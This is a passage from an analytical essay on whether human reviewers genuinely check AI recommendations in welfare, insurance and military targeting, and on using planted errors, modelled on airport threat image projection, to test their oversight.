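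People will even defend choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious raised the figure to only about a quarter. Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

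Little depended on those choices, whereas a caseworker who knows that a claimant may lose her home has more reason to pay attention. Some participants may also have noticed the swap but felt too awkward to contradict the experimenter, and participants caught more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked. The experiment is good evidence that a person can honestly defend a decision she didn't make, but it doesn't show how often reviewers do so.

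An older study of airline pilots, described by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in *Automation Bias* (1998), comes closer to their situation. In a flight simulator, a computer warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down, although they had said that such a warning alone would not be enough. When explaining the decision afterwards, about two-thirds remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. An investigator who relied on their statements would have concluded that most of them had cross-checked the warning.

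People also misjudge how more recent AI affects their work, even when they are experts doing familiar work. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, and the trial measured speed, not how well people check AI's work.

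### Reviewers who know

Suppose ten caseworkers share 1,000 cases a day and one of them stops reading the files. She would have 100 unread cases to confess to after one day and 25,000 after a working year of 250 days. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, she would have signed about 250 wrong decisions by then. Speaking up would do her the least harm on the first day, which is also when she can most easily tell herself that she was just tired.

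For a soldier, the same calculation involves deaths. An officer who approves 50 targets a day for 20 days, from a list that is wrong 10% of the time, will have mistakenly approved about 100 people as targets. If the rules require care, as Directive 3000.09 does for people who operate autonomous weapons, admitting that he did not check is also evidence that he broke them. He may say that he had no time, but his commanders can reply that he approved every target, which makes him the moral crumple zone.

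His admission would implicate other people too. Colleagues with the same workload have presumably been doing the same thing, and their commander has been promising results that depend on it. In the welfare office, if one reviewer admitted it, all the day's decisions would be in doubt, and the manager would have to fund many more reviewers. A manager who has heard the admission can no longer claim that he didn't know, so he has a reason never to ask. His staff may understand this without being told.

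Whistleblower laws give limited help because they mainly stop employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing, and do not usually excuse those people's own wrongdoing. American aviation has a scheme that goes further. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no fine or suspension, provided the breach was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

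A scheme like aviation's might work for a caseworker who realises she has been approving files for a week without checking them. If it kept aviation's exceptions, it would not cover a unit that skips checks on purpose, or one whose approvals have already led to deaths. Removing those exceptions would bring in more reports, but it would also let people escape responsibility for deaths by reporting what they did.

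### Honest reports built on approvals

If parliament asks the welfare office how many decisions a person reviewed last year, an official will probably count the approvals and rejections recorded in the software. The total matches the number of recommendations, so the official answers "all of them". The ministry adds up the figures from its offices and passes them on. Nobody in this chain has lied, but the count doesn't show whether caseworkers read any of the files.

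The files may also contain reasons that no person thought of. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the Maven targeting software uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets, and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If a lawyer accepted a draft without reading it, the file would contain the same kind of careful argument as if she had checked and corrected it line by line. An official who later read the file would have good reason to say that the strike had received legal review.

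Senior officials can therefore give assurances that are sincere but uninformative. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions, but according to Lyngaas it sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the steps leading up to a strike. A commander who approves a target is responsible for it no matter how little he knew about it, so Hegseth's statement could be true even if every approval were nominal.

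On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether a human had verified the accuracy of the school in Minab as a target. Twelve days later, according to Military Times, they were still waiting for an official explanation.

### What the military could say about a strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News that image-recognition software from Project Maven had helped narrow down the targets (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). She said that the software did not verify them and that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end".

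Moore also said that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". She may well have been right about the errors her colleagues had found. But they would have had the same impression if they had caught only the obvious errors, because they would not have known about the subtle ones.

One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars and the British newspaper The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error, a Centcom spokesperson first said there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

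*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq. The statement that Airwars quotes is narrower and concerns only whether one strike belonged to the group Moore mentioned in her interview. The spokesperson may have meant only that nobody could match Moore's round number to a list of targets, which would not prove that the military keeps no record of when it uses Maven.

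Even on the narrow reading, the two replies are hard to reconcile. If investigators had looked at how the target was chosen and ruled out AI, the military would have had a way of knowing that this strike was not among Moore's 85. More likely, the investigators found no sign of AI because they had not looked for one. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they examine whether civilians were hurt but have not explored the technology behind the choice of target.

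The public record is also incomplete on simpler facts. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, its file on the strike, mentions a December 2024 official report that admitted two civilian deaths but did not specify whether they happened in Iraq or Syria. The later investigation cites a review that admitted only one death. Al-Rawi's family received a condolence letter that did not describe the circumstances of his death.

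The military could better track AI's role in strikes. Airwars reports that the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, said the agency has a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed attached to a target until the strike, a spokesperson could look up whether AI had been involved. The spokesperson would still need other evidence to find out whether the person who approved the target had judged it.

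### What Congress has to go on

The problem came up on 16 September 2026 at a hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Oliverio reports that Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA asked whether any discernment had taken place, and raised the military's limited ability to tell what part AI had played. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed auditing decisions after they are made.

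An audit of that kind needs more than a list of approvals, and the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission had none of the records it would need from any army. The page for its hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, who came from human-rights organisations, research institutes and a university. None of the seven documents submitted for the record came from a military. One was +972 Magazine's 2024 article on Lavender, so American legislators were learning how reviewers behave partly from anonymous officers in another country's army.

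Legislators with better access have also relied on the press, at least in public. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations into the Minab strike and the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. Warner and Reed are the senior Democrats on the intelligence and armed services committees, but their letter cites "public reports" for both incidents. They may know more from secret briefings than they could put in a public letter.

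The senators want the inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, to have unrestricted access. An inspector general can question reviewers who would never have approached a journalist. That would help most with reviewers who know what they did. A reviewer who wrongly remembers checking will give an inspector the same confident answer she would give anyone else.

### A promise about nuclear weapons

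Governments have given each other assurances of this kind about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. It was important for two rivals to say this together, but the statement did not define human control or give either country a right to inspect anything or see any records.

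A president might have ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning that missiles are on their way. If he orders a launch because the system recommends one, a human has made the decision. That satisfies the promise that a human will decide, just as it would if he questioned his generals and asked for evidence from a second set of sensors. Each country's account of its procedures would be true in both cases, and its rival could not check either.

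There are still reasons to believe the promise. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so both governments would probably keep a human in the decision even without the agreement. The statement may also help officers resist a proposal for automatic launch. But these reasons give much less assurance about how well that human would judge a warning from a system that had been right for years, when waiting might mean losing the missiles on the ground.

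### What it takes for someone to speak

Nominal approval does not always stay hidden, because people sometimes speak about it. Israeli officers described their own part in approving Lavender's targets, former Cigna doctors described signing denials in batches, and officials told the Los Angeles Times what had gone wrong before the strike on Minab.

Whether anyone reports the practice depends partly on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of talking to a journalist in a given year. If n people know, the chance that at least one talks that year is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 6% for a team of six, 63% for a unit of 100 and 95% for a group of 300. In practice people influence each other, so a loyal unit may stay silent for longer, and one disclosure may prompt several more. But an army or an insurer that orders hundreds of people to approve without checking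 should expect the practice to become public.

When people approve a machine's decisions in name only, the public may not learn of it until years later. Shabibi points out that the role of Maven's software in a 2019 attack on a vehicle in Syria became public only through a book published in 2026. Cases in small teams whose work is secret may never become public, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

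The people who spoke also had something specific to describe. The Israeli officers remembered when the army stopped requiring them to look at the intelligence behind each name. Cigna's doctors had a monthly count of the cases they had handled. At Minab, the deaths at the school and an internal investigation gave officials a reason to work out what had happened.

Research on introspection casts less doubt on such testimony than it might seem to, because people remember what they did much better than why they decided to do it. The Lavender officer known as B. described his actions, including how long he spent on each target and what he listened for. If he had said that he weighed each case carefully, his testimony would have been much less reliable.

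When the drift is gradual, people have much less to describe. In the welfare office whose caseload slowly outgrows its staff, nobody orders caseworkers to spend less time on each case or writes a memo about it, and perhaps nobody notices the change. If so, n in the formula above is zero, and so is the chance of a disclosure, however brave the staff are. Someone who worked there at the start might notice the difference if she thought back. A caseworker who joins years later learns from her colleagues that a case takes half a minute, and she has no reason to think this is unusual.

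## Tests that can tell a real check from a formality

An office can stop really reviewing a machine's recommendations without anyone there noticing, but an outsider can detect this with an experiment. If a reviewer's answer depends on whether the machine is right, it should change when the machine is wrong. A tester can therefore mix wrong recommendations into the reviewer's normal work and count how many he rejects. This works even if he sincerely believes that he checks everything.

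Laboratory studies of automation bias use the same principle. But their volunteers know they are in a study, while a reviewer at work would not know which cases were tests.

### Planting errors among real cases

A *planted error* is a recommendation that the tester knows is wrong and mixes in with real ones. A tester could use planted errors in the welfare office.

1. An auditor from outside the review team picks closed claims in which an appeal has established the right answer. She changes the names and dates and attaches a wrong recommendation, with the sort of explanation the program usually gives. The program's own past mistakes are the best models, because invented ones may be easier to spot.
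2. The software places these cases at random points in the queue, in the usual format. Reviewers know that tests happen, but neither they nor their manager know when.
3. A register that the reviewers can't open lists the planted cases. If a reviewer approves one, the software stops it before a letter goes out. As a second safeguard, the invented claimant has no real address or benefit account.
4. The auditor divides the number of planted errors the reviewer rejected by the number he saw. The result is an estimate of his catch rate, h.

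Testers can withdraw a planted case only if some time passes between approval and effect. A welfare office can easily hold a letter for an hour. In a targeting system, a planted target must never reach a weapon crew, and a fault in the register could kill someone.

To rule out a reviewer who simply rejects a lot, the auditor also needs to know how often he rejects ordinary recommendations, but she does not have to find out which of those were right. That share is e × h + (1 − e) × f, where e is the machine error rate and f the false-alarm rate. Subtracting it from his catch rate gives

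h − [e × h + (1 − e) × f] = (1 − e) × (h − f).

If a reviewer's approval is nominal, he rejects planted errors at the same rate as ordinary recommendations. In the earlier example, two reviewers both agreed with the machine 97.4% of the time. The careful one would reject 80% of planted errors and 2.6% of ordinary recommendations, while the one who rejected cases at random would reject about 2.6% of each. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to catch as the machine's real ones.

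### How many planted errors it takes

A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.8 has a 20% chance of missing any one planted error, a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of missing two in a row, and a 0.03% chance of missing five in a row. The table compares this reviewer with less careful ones.

| Catch rate (h) | Misses both of two | Misses all of five | Catches at least four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
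| 0.2 | 64% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.03% | 74% |

Five planted errors are enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who never checks, while an inspector who only watches recordings might not be able to tell them apart even after thousands of cases. But five are too few for grading people, because an office that required four catches out of five would fail a careful reviewer about a quarter of the time. Even a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. For one who catches 80 out of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%.

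An inspector who wants to assess the office rather than individual reviewers can pool their results. If ten reviewers each see five planted errors and approve all 50, she has very strong evidence that the office isn't catching errors of that kind. The planted errors should vary, though, because five claims with the same mismatched name test only one skill. A reviewer who doesn't know about that problem may miss all five and catch everything else.

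Planted errors also change how reviewers work. In the earlier calculation, checking was worthwhile for a reviewer only if the machine erred in at least 2.5% of cases. Suppose the machine errs in 10 of 1,000 cases and the auditor adds 20 planted errors. About 2.9% of the cases the reviewer sees are now wrong, so checking is worthwhile again, provided she gains as much from catching a planted error as a real one. Claimants benefit while the testing continues, but the auditor can't assume that reviewers were equally careful before it began.

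### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors for decades. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to earlier research on radar operators and factory inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. In *threat image projection* (TIP), software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Governments can control which images airports use. In Britain, the Department for Transport lists approved images in its *Threat image projection library*.

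Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, explain that airports typically add fake items to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself. She should press the button in either case, so she doesn't have to guess whether she is being tested.

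*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake items, and that earlier studies elsewhere found detection rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to take extra training and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen.

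These figures don't show how well people overrule a machine's advice, because the screeners search the images themselves. The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic detection of explosives. But airports have established that an employer can run such tests on a very large scale during normal work. The study covers nearly 1.2 million fake items shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years.

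Buser and colleagues also examined whether screeners who catch fake items catch real ones. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the airport checkpoint, and a screener's TIP results predicted how well she did. Earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study they cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

Ranking screeners takes far more fake items than exposing someone who never looks. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. At that airport, where 2.9% of bags received a fake item, a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,450 bags. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the screener. The Spearman–Brown formula,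 which fitted their data, relates reliability to the length of a test:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁),

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. Starting from 100 items and a reliability of 0.7, it gives about 170 items for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9.

### Bad fakes

Planted errors lose much of their value if people can recognise them. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners judged 34% of 600 threat image projection (TIP) images unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had added an item to loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% when it had added one to a bag or suitcase.

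Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. If screeners had caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88% would mean that they had caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so the error would be modest. But a screener who had learned to spot only the unrealistic images could score 34% without catching any realistic threats.

Test images can also be too easy to tell screeners apart. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 cabin baggage screeners who caught so many fake items that their scores hardly differed. Even over seven months, the correlation between screeners' results on odd and even days was only 0.33. Among 74 checked baggage screeners, who saw harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month. Police experts had selected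 64 bombs for that test, and the designers combined each with eight bags of varying difficulty.

The test for checked luggage also included the same bags without bombs, so the researchers could measure false alarms. This matters because people differ in how readily they raise the alarm. In the cabin-baggage study, screeners raised it on anywhere from 0% to 19% of the bags without a fake item.

A good score at the X-ray screen also doesn't guarantee that the whole checkpoint works. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Johnson Touts Improvements at TSA, But Problems Persist*, American government testers got mock explosives and weapons past airport screeners in more than 95% of their attempts in 2015. Those tests were done in a different country and also covered equipment and procedures, so their results can differ this much from the European ones without contradicting them.

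Planting a target whose coordinates contradict its own file would test whether human reviewers read the file before approving a strike. The file for the Minab target apparently contained no such contradiction. To learn whether reviewers would catch a mistake like the one at Minab, a tester would have to plant a target whose file looks sound but which recent satellite images show to be a school.

### Tests that use only real cases

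An organisation that doesn't want false cases in its queue can have a second person review some real ones without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. Suppose the second reviewer finds 15 wrong recommendations, which a third person confirms, and the first reviewer had rejected 12 of them. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is then about 80%, even though nobody knows the total number of errors. The estimate is too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as they would if both trusted an outdated database.

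The EU's AI Act already requires something similar for biometric identification. If a system identifies a person from biometric data, such as an image of a face, Article 14 forbids acting on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. It also exempts police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

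Another test is to withhold the machine's recommendation in a random share of cases. Suppose caseworkers agree with the recommendation 97% of the time when they can see it, but reach the same answer only 80% of the time when they can't. Seeing the recommendation then changes the answer in at least 17% of cases. Some of those changes may correct caseworkers' mistakes, so the tester still has to find out which answers were right. The tester can also compare how long the decisions take. A caseworker who needs ten minutes without a recommendation but only 20 seconds with one has probably not been making her own assessment. But when the recommendation is missing, she knows she has to think, so the test is better at showing whether she can judge a case than whether she usually does.

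The office could instead have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's, as the dermatologists did in their trial, so that a tester can see who changes it. Baum and Laux point out that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether she forms her judgment without relying on the system. Reviewers can still cheat. If the program recommends refusal in 90% of cases, someone who enters "refuse" every time will match it that often without opening a file. The employer also has to pay for a full assessment of every case, which removes much of the reason for buying the program.

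Auditors can also re-examine a sample of finished cases. The sample must include recommendations the reviewer approved as well as those he rejected, because the approved ones contain the errors he missed. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, the careful reviewer leaves about 4 errors among 974 approvals, and the random one leaves about 19. In a sample of 200 approvals, an auditor would find an average of 0.8 errors for the careful reviewer and 4 for the random one. Chance could easily hide that difference, so she might have to re-examine several hundred files to learn as much as she would from a few planted errors. But the errors she finds are ones the machine actually made.

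Minimum viewing times are not much of a test, since reviewers can simply sit them out.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test whether an organisation meets its oversight duties under the Act. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test would have the overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and correctly override them.

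A checklist takes few resources, but an organisation can pass it with oversight that doesn't work. Experiments need people trained in research methods, and their results may not apply to another workplace. Organisations may also have to repeat them when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That could miss the worst offices, because one that employs reviewers only for their signatures can still have training certificates and a working stop button, and so get a clear pass. A regulator would do better to pick some offices at random and plant errors for their reviewers to catch.

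Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any arrangement after the fact. When they wrote, European and international standards bodies were still drafting theirs. Some duties will be hard to test under any standard. Under the Act, oversight is meant to protect fundamental rights, including fairness, but people define fairness in conflicting ways. A tester can plant an error only where people agree enough on the right answer.

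More recent work still focuses on what overseers can do. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with methods for verifying them. For a human in the loop, an assessor would confirm that an operator can take control at any time, and assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. A reviewer who approves everything would pass the first check if the override button worked, and would fail the second only if the assessor tested him with something like planted errors.

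*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers can do only so much by reacting to what software agents do. It proposes that people set an agent's limits in advance and revise them after inspecting what it did. To test this kind of oversight, a tester would have to give the agent a task that goes beyond its limits rather than plant errors in an approval queue. The tester would then see whether the limits hold and check whether anyone tightens them after a failure.

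The paper also suggests that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, could be responsible for this work, because Article 26 makes deployers assign competent people to oversee the system. It makes sense for deployers to run the tests too, because a software company that tests its product on rested volunteers can't see how a welfare office's own caseworkers perform on a day when they have 29 seconds per case.

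### Who can run the tests

A company controls its own queue, so it can plant errors in it at any time. A regulator could require these tests and supply the cases. Test results from US airports suggest that the regulator should also run some of the tests. In *Aviation Security* (2016), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested airport screeners. Local TSA staff had organised covert tests at their own airports. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than in the local tests.

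TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, staff said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed over the following six months, after headquarters discussed the contractor's findings with local managers. So self-testing can improve if someone independent checks the results.

Test programmes can also lapse unnoticed. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no TIP results to the national database, and the TSA had switched TIP off for an extended period on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible. The TSA had no process to check whether every airport had reported. GAO has since marked its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

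A rival state would face much greater difficulties. It would have to put false targets into another army's live operations, where a mistake could lead to a real attack. To make them convincing, it would need to know what the army's files look like and which sources they draw on. The results would be even more sensitive, since an enemy could use a list of the false targets that operators approved to work out how to deceive them. The US government will not even publish the TIP score its airport screeners must reach, and it classifies the results of the covert tests.

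An army that did admit foreign testers could prepare for them. Suppose it has 20 targeting teams with equal workloads and lets the testers examine two. It could staff those two with its best people and give them ten minutes per target. If they caught 80% of planted errors while the other 18 teams approved everything, the army as a whole would catch 8%. The testers could prevent this by choosing teams at random and arriving without notice, but only if they knew about all 20.

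National auditors could avoid most of these problems. An inspector general can have access to secret files and the authority to inspect a military command without warning. GAO's report is a useful model for publishing the results, because it withheld the screeners' scores but disclosed that the covert tests had been unreliable. A foreign government would still have to trust the other side's auditor, and it might do so to some extent if that auditor had a record of embarrassing the government it works for.

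Testers can plant errors safely in exercises, since nobody fires at a simulated target, and allies could plant them for each other. But operators in an exercise know that someone is watching and that no lives depend on their speed. Catching the errors therefore shows only what they can do under good conditions. There is little reason to expect operators who miss them to do better in a war.

States could also exchange results, including the number and kinds of errors they planted. A state could deposit a hash of its test schedule beforehand, as in the glass-box scheme, so that it could not later leave out the tests that went badly. It still could not prove that nobody had warned the operators. An ally might accept its word, but a rival that suspects cheating has little reason to.

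### Authority and willingness to refuse

A reviewer who catches every planted error in a test may still approve a bad target later because she is exhausted or her commander wants it approved. Faas and colleagues summarise four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Planted errors mainly test her knowledge and her attention at the time of the test.

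Attention is the easiest of these to test more thoroughly. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre on airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began missing more fake items after only ten minutes, and their performance declined faster as the shift went on. Testers should therefore spread planted errors over whole shifts, including nights and the busiest days.

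An auditor can test a reviewer's authority by tracking planted errors after the reviewer rejects them. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, but a manager reverses 70% of those rejections without looking at the file. Only 24% of the errors stay rejected. The auditor should therefore count final decisions, because counting the reviewer's rejections would give 80%.

Willingness to refuse is harder to test. Regular testing may make refusing easier, because a caseworker can tell a manager who complains that she thought the case was a test. An officer who doubts the intelligence on a man his unit has been hunting for weeks can't use that excuse. He knows the target is real, and no tester could plant a convincing substitute. An auditor would have to look for earlier cases in which someone in his position refused, and find out what happened to the target and to that person's career.
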